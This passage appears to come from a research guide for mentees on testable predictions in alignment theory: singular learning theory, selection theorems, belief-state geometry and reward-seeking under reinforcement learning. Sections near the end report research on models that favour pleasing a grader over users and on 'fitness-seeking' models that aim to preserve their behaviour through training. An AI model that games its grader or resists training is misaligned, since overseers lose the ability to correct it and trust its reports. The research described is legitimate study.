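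The prediction is that during training a network will first settle into a simpler solution and later move to a more accurate one, so the loss will fall as the learning coefficient rises. Deriving this prediction from the theorem requires at least three additional assumptions.

The most doubtful assumption is that Bayesian learning can stand in for gradient descent. A Bayesian learner compares every region at once, whereas gradient descent moves a single network in small steps and may never reach a better region. Also, *n* in the theorem is the number of examples, but in many training runs the data set stays the same and only the number of steps grows. Researchers treat more steps as if they were more data, which no theorem justifies in general.

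Another assumption is that a local measurement is enough. The theorem compares whole regions that each contain a minimum of the loss, but researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes the neighbourhood of one network. In the middle of training, that network is probably not at a minimum.

The formula also becomes exact only as the amount of data, *n*, grows without limit. With realistic amounts of data, the omitted constants may determine which solution is favored.

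### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues take a random walk. Starting from the trained network, each step moves the weights a little downhill on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards where they began. The estimate is

λ̂ = (*n* ÷ log *n*) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

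When the loss is bowl-shaped, the noise raises it by the same average amount in each direction, and each direction contributes ½ after multiplication. The estimate for a regular model is therefore *d*/2, which is the correct value. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance contributes ¼, and a direction in which the loss stays constant contributes nothing. With 10,000 examples the multiplier is 1,086, so a walk that raises the average loss by 0.01 gives an estimate of about 11.

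According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the pull should be weak enough for the walk to cover the whole minimum but strong enough to keep it out of neighbouring ones. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), by Ji, Wang and Sun, gives a formula for the effect of the pull's strength in an ordinary bowl. If the data hold a weight in place *h* times as strongly as the pull does, that direction contributes ½ × *h* ÷ (1 + *h*). This is 0.495 when *h* is 99 but only 0.25 when *h* is 1, which would make an ordinary direction look like one where the loss rises with the fourth power of distance.

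Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. This is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, but many combinations of matrices give the same product. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had already worked out the exact learning coefficients for these networks. The estimates closely matched the true values in networks with up to 100 million parameters, even when the walk began from a solution found by ordinary training.

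No such check is possible for most networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) provides upper limits for one simple class. These could show that an estimate is too high, but not that it is correct. Lau and colleagues therefore only compare estimates between similar models. In ResNet18, an image network, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. Lau and colleagues were testing whether these settings favour simplicity, but none of the settings appears in the free energy formula. The result therefore supports the LLC as a useful measurement more than it supports the theorem.

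### Pentagons and hexagons

When Timaeus was founded in October 2023, its two main doubts about using the theory in deep learning were whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities at sufficient scale and whether the predictions held for realistic models. The results on deep linear networks were encouraging on the first question. The most exact test of a prediction, however, comes from a toy model.

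In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network that compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one feature is active at a time. The network represents each feature as an arrow in a plane, and in many of its good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A hexagon stores all six features, while a pentagon stores only five.

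The network has 18 parameters, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 9. Rotating the hexagon doesn't affect the output, which frees one direction and reduces λ to 8.5. The pentagon also leaves the unused feature's three parameters free to vary, so its λ is 7. The losses are 0.06874 for the pentagon and 0.04819 for the hexagon. Chen and colleagues also estimated the difference in the constant terms, assuming that it came mainly from the prior, which penalises the hexagon's larger weights by an extra 2.75. The hexagon should therefore take over when

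0.02055 × *n* = 1.5 × log *n* + 2.75

The solution is *n* = 601. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior for ten data sets of each size, and the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

Chen and colleagues present this as a prediction, and by Worrall's standard it is a strong one even if the samples came first, because the losses, coefficients and prior come from the set-up, not from the samples. The weak point is the constant, without which the formula puts the switch at about 445. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't understand such terms well, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether they would have made the same assumption about the constant if the samples had shown a switch at 450.

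The posterior test doesn't involve gradient descent. When Chen and colleagues trained 30 networks from a four-sided starting arrangement, about a quarter of them moved from one arrangement to another. Each drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC, as they expected from the theory. But they never saw training turn a pentagon into a hexagon, although this was the clearest transition in the posterior. The two solutions may be too far apart, or the barrier between them too high, for small steps to cross.

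They responded with a weaker hypothesis, that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior even if some posterior transitions never happen in training. Of the eight kinds of transition they had seen, six probably had a counterpart, and the evidence on the other two was inconclusive. This was an interpretation after the fact. The estimator also gave negative values for some very free arrangements, although a learning coefficient can't be negative. It still ranked the arrangements correctly.

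### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues studied a language model with about 3 million parameters in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They estimated its LLC throughout training and marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five stages. They then looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, an induction circuit formed, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

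The researchers expected stages because of SLT and used the LLC curve to find the boundaries, but they worked out what each stage meant only afterwards. A researcher who tries enough measurements will find something that changes in almost any stretch of training. The result is more convincing because other training runs produced similar boundaries, and because ordinary measures of curvature didn't show the boundaries clearly in a smaller model that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples.

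Contrary to the simple prediction, the LLC fell during the language model's third stage. It also fell in the smaller model between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while accuracy on typical inputs kept improving. Under the free energy formula, a solution that is both simpler and more accurate is better for any amount of data, unless the constants or multiplicities favour the other one. A Bayesian learner would then have had no reason to start with the worse solution, so the delay in reaching the better one probably comes from the path gradient descent takes. Hoogland and colleagues noticed that many weights near the smaller model's output shrank to zero in this period, which may partly explain the fall, but they describe a full explanation as an open problem.

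Timaeus had hoped to find sudden phase transitions, but reported in early 2024 that the changes were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, and began to call them developmental stages. The new name is more accurate, but it also makes the idea harder to refute, because a gradual change is no longer evidence against it.

In a later test, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 examples. Each sequence followed a hidden rule from a fixed set of between one and 32,768 rules, or from an unlimited set in one version. A transformer can solve this with a general method that works for any rule of the same type, or it can memorise the set and identify which rule each sequence follows. It memorises when the set is small and uses the general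 method when the set is large. The test concerned a known puzzle, which is that for sets of intermediate size the transformer starts with the general method and later abandons it for memorisation.

SLT's explanation of that reversal is that the general method is simpler, while memorisation is more accurate on the training rules. This is a retrodiction, because other researchers had already observed the reversal. But the explanation also implies that memorisation has the higher LLC, which could have turned out to be false. Timaeus reports that the measured complexity of the memorising solution grew with the number of rules, until it was too complex to learn. By the free energy formula, if a larger set of rules doubled memorisation's extra complexity and halved its gain in accuracy, the switch would need slightly more than four times as much data. Predicting that ratio would be a much harder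 test than predicting which solution has the higher LLC, since almost any measure of complexity will be higher for a network that has memorised more.

### Single attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues returned to the two-layer language model to examine its attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text. They let the random walk change only one head's weights, which gives an LLC for that head. They could also measure the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code.

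Some of the findings were interpretations. Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shape of their LLC curves during training, and the groups matched types they had identified by other methods. Heads that follow a simple procedure, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with lower LLCs than heads that memorise many common phrases. Wang and colleagues say it was not obvious beforehand how the LLC would relate to these types.

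The paper states other predictions before reporting its results. Programmers often repeat variable names and syntax, so induction heads should have a higher LLC on code than on general text. Heads that memorise phrases uncommon in code should have a lower one. The measurements agreed with both predictions. Two induction heads with nearly equal LLCs on general text differed on code, so the paper predicted that the one with the higher LLC on code would specialise in code-like patterns. Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn and looked at where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, those cases tended to involve punctuation and other structural patterns, as predicted.

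This is a good sequence for a mentee to imitate, because a measurement suggested a hypothesis that a different method could check. But the predictions don't depend on Watanabe's theorem, because anyone who thinks that disturbing a useful part does more harm than disturbing a useless one would expect the same results on code.

### Models with a billion parameters or more

In its review of 2024, Timaeus wrote that it had scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters, and that this removed its main concerns about their practicality. A few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements, even in large models. Methods borrowed from modern optimisers also helped. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses one such sampler, which adapts its step size to each parameter. But consistent measurements can still be wrong, and the exact LLC isn't known for any language model, so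 the estimates can't be checked against it. Wang and colleagues had argued only that the estimates probably rank heads in the right order.

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues published a more demanding test on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters and 154 public training checkpoints. The model had to match nested brackets, a task with a known exact algorithm. They disabled and altered parts of the model to identify a five-stage circuit that matches the brackets, without using any information about the loss landscape. They then measured the landscape around the model's 144 heads and other components.

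They derived the expected result mathematically. The more a model relies on a component, the more harm removing it should do and the more tightly the data should constrain its weights, so the two should change together during training. Changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51. However, this mostly reflected a trend across the whole model, and the measure of constraint was total curvature, which researchers used long before SLT. A count of the tightly constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, did distinguish between components. It followed changes in importance across the model's components in general, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

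The same work casts doubt on earlier measurements at this scale. With the usual settings, the random walk moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it had left the neighbourhood of the trained network. With a pull strong enough to prevent this, the estimate depended on little except the pull. Ji and colleagues kept their samples within a region where the predictions stayed the same. Other groups have applied the LLC and related methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their results may still be useful for comparing models, but a mentee should check how far the walk went before calling any of them local.

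### Does SLT explain generalisation?

Some readers took SLT to explain why networks that could easily memorise their training data usually do well on new data. In November 2023, Joar Skalse, who had worked on this question himself, argued that it doesn't. His main example was a learner with 15 parameters that fits the curve

*f*(*x*) = θ₁*x*⁴ + θ₂θ₃*x*³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆*x*² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀*x* + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

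Suppose a model sees one data point, where *x* and *f*(*x*) are both 1. Skalse said that singular learning theory favours *f*(*x*) = *x*⁴, because that solution fixes only one parameter and leaves more freedom in the others, whereas most people would guess that *f*(*x*) is always 1.

His conclusion is right in the limit, but for a slightly different reason than he gave. Whichever function is the true one, each of the five terms contributes ½ to λ, so λ is 5/2. A product of *k* parameters that has to equal zero behaves like the cross and adds *k* − 1 to the multiplicity *m*, so *m* is 11 for *x*⁴ and 7 for the constant. The higher multiplicity gives *x*⁴ the lower free energy.

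Skalse's broader objection is that a low learning coefficient goes with a simple function only if the model's parameters correspond to functions in the right way, which SLT assumes. He thought they probably do in neural networks, but that this was what a theory of generalisation had to explain. A defender of SLT thought the polynomial was unrepresentative. Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and when two neighbouring pieces line up, the point where they meet can move without changing the function. In such networks, simpler functions leave the parameters more freedom to vary without changing the function.

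Daniel Murfet of Timaeus conceded most of the argument. He distinguished between how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, which he thought SLT came close to resolving, and why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, which he agreed it did not explain. He still thought SLT made the second question more precise. In Watanabe's theory, a certain average error on new data is approximately

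*L*₀ + (λ + ν) ÷ *n*

where *L*₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν measures how much the loss fluctuates between samples. One can then ask why *L*₀, λ and ν are small for neural networks, and Murfet said he knew little about that. He also accepted that some introductions to SLT had misled people, and said that he saw its value in understanding phase transitions and the emergence of structure. Skalse agreed that it might well help there. A mentee therefore can't derive from SLT alone that a network will generalise, but can derive how it should move between solutions.

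### Local search and finite data

Critics often object that gradient descent is a local search and a Bayesian learner is not. Skalse wasn't worried about this because he thought experiments had shown that the two were quite similar. Murfet saw a larger gap, and the missing hexagons support him. Another researcher, Dmitry Vaintrob, argued that the distinction is needed to explain why networks sometimes memorise sums in clock arithmetic when they could learn the general method. Skalse replied that memorisation has some posterior probability, so it should happen some of the time. An experiment could settle this by training a thousand small networks and comparing the proportion that memorise with the proportion among samples from the posterior.

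Vaintrob's more serious objection applies even if learning is Bayesian. Watanabe's theorem holds for a fixed model as the data grow without limit, but real networks have so many parameters that the theorem might require an unattainable amount of data. It also requires that the parameters' freedom be exact. If the small network's error were *w*₁²*w*₂² + 0.0001 × (*w*₁² + *w*₂²), the centre of the cross would be an ordinary minimum with λ = 1. With a thousand examples, the added term would make little difference, so the theorem would give the wrong coefficient for that amount of data.

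Vaintrob gave two cases in which he thinks SLT's numbers are wrong even in their largest term. The first is clock arithmetic, where a different theory correctly predicts how a Bayesian network learns. In that theory, the main part of the free energy comes from random variation in each neuron's weights, and no single solution dominates. The number that replaces λ isn't a rational number, which a learning coefficient must be.

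Vaintrob's other case is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT gives a useful answer if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks, the *i*th largest value is roughly proportional to *i* to the power −0.4. The 100th and 101st values then differ by only 0.4 per cent, so no gap separates the large values from the small ones. Vaintrob reported that SLT incorrectly predicts even the rate at which free energy grows in this case, though he only outlined the calculation.

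He nevertheless admires Timaeus's experiments. He regards the LLC estimate as something like heat capacity in physics, and thinks it can be informative whether or not Watanabe's formula applies. The experiments fit this view well, since only the toy model work tested the formula numerically, and the work on attention heads would make sense without it.

His view also suggests a test that a mentee could run on a small network. If the theorem applies, the estimate should level off at a fixed value as the noise in the random walk decreases. Vaintrob believes the estimate doesn't level off in most cases of interest. The mentee could decide beforehand which noise levels to use and how much drift would count as failure, then try the procedure first on a deep linear network, where the correct value is known.

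## Selection theorems: predicting what training builds into a system

Singular learning theory is meant to predict which solution a network will reach and when. Selection theorems instead describe what successful systems have in common, however those systems developed. For example, animals that stay in one place, such as sponges and corals, don't usually develop brains, and a biologist can notice this without tracing how any of them evolved. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth suggests trying to turn that observation into a general theorem about agents.

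A selection theorem has three parts: a selection pressure, a kind of environment, and a property that the pressure produces there. For example, a trader might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and pay a penny for each swap to a preferred fruit. After three swaps, the trader has the original fruit and three pence less. The selection pressure is that traders who keep losing money go out of business, and the environment is a market that offers such swaps. The property is behaviour equivalent to maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Coherence theorems show that a strategy has this property if no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some.

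Coherence theorems show that some strategies are wasteful, but the theorist has to add the claim that selection, such as bankruptcy, removes them. The theorems also don't determine how the trader works internally, since many different mechanisms could produce the same trades. Wentworth wants better theorems that cover an agent's components, what passes between them and how they correspond to the physical system. The natural abstraction hypothesis would become such a theorem if someone proved that training favours widely shared summaries.

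Wentworth recommended the programme to newcomers because it requires little background reading. He lists checking an existing theorem against a real system as one way to contribute, and says this is "most useful when it fails". When he tried to apply coherence theorems to financial markets, he found that they didn't fit. That led him to the idea that a system with internal state can behave like a committee, with several utility functions instead of one.

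### From the best system to the trained one

A proof about the best possible system doesn't by itself predict what gradient descent will find. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. Both strategies earn full reward in those levels, so a theorem about the highest-scoring agents can predict only what the two have in common. To predict which one training will produce, a mentee also needs a theory of the learning process.

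A system's behaviour may also reveal little about its internals. A machine that adds two single-digit numbers could follow a rule or look up the answer in a table with 100 entries. A theorem that derives a property from behaviour alone can't distinguish the two machines, so a mentee who uses it needs a further argument to predict anything about a network's internal activity.

### A mentored project on modules

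Wentworth mentored a team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp that wanted to prove a selection theorem about modules, which are parts of a system with many internal connections and few connections to the rest. Humans have separate hearts and livers, but in small networks produced by simulated evolution, everything tends to affect everything else. Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and their colleagues hoped to explain when modules form. Modular networks might be easier to understand, and a network's goals might even be located in a module that researchers could find.

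They started from an experiment that the biologists Kashtan and Alon published in 2005. Small networks received a grid four pixels wide and two high as input, and were evolved to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right. The networks that evolved for this fixed task were not modular. When the task kept alternating between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks reportedly developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs. Only the final part had to change when the task switched.

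The team tried to derive this result. If a module contains a tenth of a network's parameters and a new task affects only that module, the search for a new solution involves a tenth as many dimensions, so a modular network should adapt faster. But when the team repeated the network experiment, they got tangled networks under both fixed and alternating tasks, across many mutation rates, population sizes and ways of selecting parents. The failure wasn't conclusive, because they hadn't copied the original selection method exactly or tried a second experiment from 2005 that used logic circuits. Still, they argued that an effect as general as the biologists had proposed shouldn't depend on such details.

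The failure exposed a gap in the derivation. A tangled network might happen to need even fewer changes than a modular one to switch between two particular tasks, and repeatedly alternating between those tasks could select for such networks. The team also found a 2013 experiment on the same pixel task, in which a penalty for connections produced modules without alternation. The modular networks then adapted faster to a single task switch. This fits the idea that modules help with unfamiliar changes, while a tangled network can do better on a change it has undergone repeatedly.

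That repair leads to a new prediction. If tasks share the same subtasks but vary at random and never repeat, modular networks should have the advantage, because training can't tune a network to a particular switch. But the repair doesn't explain why Kashtan and Alon got modules by alternating between two tasks. The team acknowledged that their own result might instead have occurred because their search method couldn't find modular solutions at all.

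They also lacked a good definition of a module. A common measure, *Q*, adds up, for each module, the share of all connections that lie inside it minus the share expected by chance. Imagine two triangles joined by a single link. There are seven connections, with three inside each triangle, and each triangle has half of the connection ends. Chance would put (½)², or a quarter, of the connections inside each triangle, so

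*Q* = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36

If all six points counted as one module, *Q* would be zero. Researchers look for the division with the highest *Q* and compare that *Q* with the value for randomly placed connections.

To compute *Q* for a neural network, a researcher first has to decide how to translate its weights into connection strengths. Two strong connections may cancel each other out, in which case *Q* counts communication that doesn't happen. The team found that one translation could indicate significant modularity where another indicated none. They considered measuring shared information instead, but two parts that never communicate can share a lot of information if both preserve the input.

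The definition of a modular change of task had a different problem. The team counted a change as modular if two networks, each perfect at one of the tasks, could differ in only one module. A reader pointed out that a large network may need only a tenth of its parameters for a task. Almost any two tasks would then qualify, because the two networks could differ in that tenth and match in the unused nine-tenths. The team agreed that this was a problem.

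By then they had several theories, few results and only one person writing code for experiments, so they published a list of ten experiments for others to run. They had already tested one idea on the list, an implication of one of their theories that modular solutions lie in broader regions of the loss landscape, where changing the weights hurts performance less. This seemed to hold for small networks on the pixel task, and they asked others to replicate the result.

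A reader tried the first experiment on the list, training networks to calculate either *x* + *y* or *ax* + *by* from pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. In the second version, *a* and *b* were random nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). Both versions used *x* + *y* for the last ten of the 100 epochs. To measure modularity, the reader replaced one digit and calculated how much the network's internal activity changed relative to the size of that activity. In a modular network, activity in the part that handles the other digit shouldn't change.

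The score averaged about 0.68 with the fixed task and 0.55 with the varying one, with roughly four runs of each. It fell as predicted, but the reader wasn't satisfied with the measure. One reason to distrust it is that rotating two patterns of activity together in the space of possible activities doesn't change the distance between them. If two digits had separate neurons, a rotation could mix them across all the neurons without changing the score. A mentee could instead count the neurons that respond to one digit and not the other, and predict a higher count in networks trained on varying tasks.

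### Why capable agents need a model of the world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model predicts what would happen if someone intervened. For example, a doctor who knows only that fever and infection tend to go together will start missing infections if the hospital gives every patient a drug that lowers fevers.

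The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent's decisions change. Suppose 80 per cent of patients have an infection, and a doctor prescribes antibiotics whenever infection is more likely than not. The hospital tells the doctor that it has already cured a random fraction *q* of all patients. The chance of infection falls to 0.8 × (1 − *q*), so the doctor stops prescribing when *q* passes 0.375. Someone who knows the doctor's rule can use that point to calculate the original infection rate, 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Richens and Everitt show that in almost all environments, enough tests of this kind reveal every causal relationship that affects the outcome.

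The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to know which change has occurred and cope with changes to every relevant variable, including mixtures of changes. Its decision can't affect the environment, so the theorem applies to a forecaster but not to a driver. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links.

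Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision. They measured how often the method found the wrong causal structure as the simulated agents' decisions got worse. The experiment tests how well a causal model can be recovered from an agent's decisions, not whether ordinary training produces an agent that meets the theorem's conditions. They note that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't guarantee success, since the training data may not contain enough information to identify one.

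Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered changes of goal instead. Their agent can see the complete state of a world that has finitely many states and fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let *P* be the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Then an outsider can estimate *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

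√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

When *P* is 0.8, for example, the bound gives these values:

| Longest goal, *n* | Shortfall, δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

An agent that often fails at very long goals must therefore contain as much information about this transition as one that rarely fails at moderately long goals. Rare events are an exception. If *P* is 0.001, an agent with a shortfall of 0.1 on goals of up to 100 steps could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability.

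The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. As a simplified example, imagine a lever that opens a door with probability 0.8. The agent succeeds by getting either at most *k* openings from 100 pulls or more than *k*, and its first move commits it to one of these options. A competent agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 60 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 95. It switches at around 80, which reveals the lever's probability. With a shortfall of 0.1, the agent can choose the less likely option only when that option has at least a 47 per cent chance, so it can't switch far from 80.

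The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only the immediate results of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind doesn't have to encode any useful limits on the probabilities. A mentee can therefore test the prediction that agents trained on longer goals should reveal more about their world than agents trained on immediate ones.

The theorem is proved, so an experiment that met all its assumptions could not contradict it. Richens and colleagues therefore learned more by testing agents that violated one assumption. They generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on different amounts of experience from it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. But average performance was good, and the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.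 This suggests that the result holds under weaker assumptions than the proof requires, at least in small worlds.

Its conclusion is about behaviour, though. The agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the world's rules, but this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan or that a researcher could find one in its internal activity. An agent may also know a lot about its world but plan so badly that this method misses that knowledge.

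The proof also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, which real-world agents can't. Cifuentes, the fellow in Altair's programme, works on agents with this limitation. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) concerns selection theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty. Altair and two colleagues have also analysed the world models of agents that earn as much reward as possible.

### Predicting the shape of a network's beliefs

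The best example of a prediction about internals comes from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). The selection pressure is training to predict the next symbol, and the environment is a hidden process that generates the symbols. The predicted property is that the network's activity will represent what an ideal observer would believe about the process's hidden state.

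Suppose the process has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it shows the current state's own symbol with probability 0.8 and the other symbol with probability 0.2. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or switches. If *b* is the observer's probability that the current state is A, then after seeing symbol A, the probability that the next state is A is

*b*′ = (0.9 × 0.8*b* + 0.1 × 0.2(1 − *b*)) ÷ (0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*))

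Starting from even odds, one A raises the belief to 0.74 and a second raises it to about 0.84. Further A's can't raise it above about 0.87, because the state may always have just changed. Order also matters, since an A followed by a B leaves the belief at 0.43, while a B followed by an A leaves it at 0.57.

Finding these beliefs inside a network would not be very surprising. The probability that the next symbol is A is 0.2 + 0.6*b*, and the network has to calculate that anyway to make its prediction. A researcher who finds *b* may have found only the network's output in another form.

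Shai and colleagues give a simple process in which an observer can hold different beliefs about the process's state but give the next symbol the same odds. The process repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random digit, and the observer doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence begins. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. The next digit is a 50-50 guess in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. A network that represented the observer's beliefs, rather than only the next-digit odds, would distinguish the two cases.

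A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries information about the past only in its internal state, so to predict perfectly it has to keep distinctions that will matter later. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols at every step, so it could discard such a distinction and recompute it later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implication is much less obvious for transformers. Their prediction therefore needs a substantial extra assumption to connect the theory to transformers, which also makes the prediction riskier.

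The researchers first trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three symbols. An observer's beliefs about three states can be drawn as a point inside a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The transformer represented each position in the text with 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to look for a flat plane in that 64-dimensional space where each sequence would land near its predicted point, and the fractal appeared.

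A regression that combines 64 numbers might produce an impressive picture by accident, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. They fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and got a similar error on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the picture collapsed to a point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the network's design alone didn't produce it.

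A second process provided a better test than the fractal, because in the fractal's process next-symbol odds largely preserve the distances between beliefs. The second process produces two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer can have 36 distinct beliefs about it, many of which give the same next-symbol odds. Distances between the true beliefs closely matched distances in the transformer's representation, with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For distances between next-symbol odds, *R*² was only 0.31. The transformer had therefore kept information that was not needed to predict the next symbol.

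But the researchers found this pattern only when they combined the activity of every layer, not in any single layer, including the final one. The theory allows for this, since the last layer needs only the next-symbol odds, but it doesn't specify which layers will contain the pattern. A mentee repeating the experiment should decide in advance to test the combined layers.

At a hackathon in June 2024, Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which the theory covers more directly. At the same event, Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The theory of optimal prediction therefore can't explain why a linear decoder works on trained transformers. Gradient descent could have found a solution like Goldstein's, and nobody had derived in advance that it wouldn't.

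The original experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. The hidden process behind ordinary text would have far more states than a language model has dimensions, so any representation of beliefs must be compressed, and the theory doesn't yet specify how. Shai and colleagues also showed only that the network represents the beliefs, not that it uses them to update its predictions. To test that, a mentee could change the network's activity to match a different belief and check whether later predictions change as the formula requires. The paper also proposes predictions that these experiments didn't test, including how quickly a model should adapt to a particular user as a conversation gets longer.

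### What reinforcement learning selects for

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The behaviour that scores well is usually the intended behaviour, so a model that aims only for a high score can do as well as one that aims to help users, just as running right worked as well as seeking the coin.

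Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the companion paper to Højmark's study, describes a way to separate the two. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents to make each model believe that its grader wanted one thing while users or developers wanted another. They measured how often the model did what each party preferred. They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions more often did what the grader preferred.

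This is good evidence that something in that run favoured reward-seeking, but it doesn't identify the cause. Later versions had trained for longer and were more capable, and they may have become better at detecting what a grader rewards without becoming more inclined to pursue it. A general theory of selection has to predict which features of training favour reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that breaks down changes in how common a trait is into separate, measurable training pressures. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate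 even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is diverse enough.

A rough calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose each round of training multiplies the weight of every strategy that works by 1.1. Pleasing the grader works in every kind of task, but starts with a thousandth of the weight of a habit that works in only one kind. If all 120 rounds use the same kind of task, both grow equally and the ratio doesn't change. With two kinds of task and 60 rounds of each, each habit grows for only 60 rounds, while pleasing the grader grows for all 120. Its weight relative to each habit rises by a factor of 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300, to about a third. With four kinds and 30 rounds of each, the factor is 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, and pleasing the grader ends up with about five times each habit's weight.

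The calculation assumes that success in one kind of task strengthens the general strategy in all the others. If a network learns separate ways of scoring well with the grader for coding and for mathematics, the advantage disappears. The calculation also assumes that the model produces the strategy often enough for training to reinforce it, since a strategy with an initial probability of one in a billion might never appear.

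Van der Weij and colleagues verified their decomposition on several training pipelines and models, which supports it as an account of how traits spread. This doesn't establish that greater variety favours reward-seeking, because the decomposition could correctly describe the pressures in a given run even if variety had no such effect. Højmark's experiment, which came out months earlier, compared stages of one run, so it doesn't isolate variety either. A direct test would train copies of the same model on five, 50 and 500 kinds of task with equal computing power, then apply the conflicting documents to each copy and check that all the copies had absorbed them equally well. The prediction would fail if the copies with more varied training didn't side with the grader more often than the others.

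Even a success wouldn't establish exactly what training had selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible. For example, a model might aim to preserve its current behaviour through training, and would please the grader because high-scoring behaviour usually survives. An experimenter could distinguish this from reward-seeking by adding documents stating that the developers will discard the highest-scoring versions. A reward-seeking model would still try for the highest score, while the other would avoid it.

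## Whether the requirement pulls theory toward what can be tested now

Researchers could test ideas about reward-seeking because they had models in which to look for it. Altair, who runs the Dovetail fellowship, thinks theorists of agency have no such models. *Agent foundations*, which Altair published in August 2025, argues against expecting experiments from these theorists, and many of the replies to this argument are in the comments.

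### Why Altair doesn't run experiments

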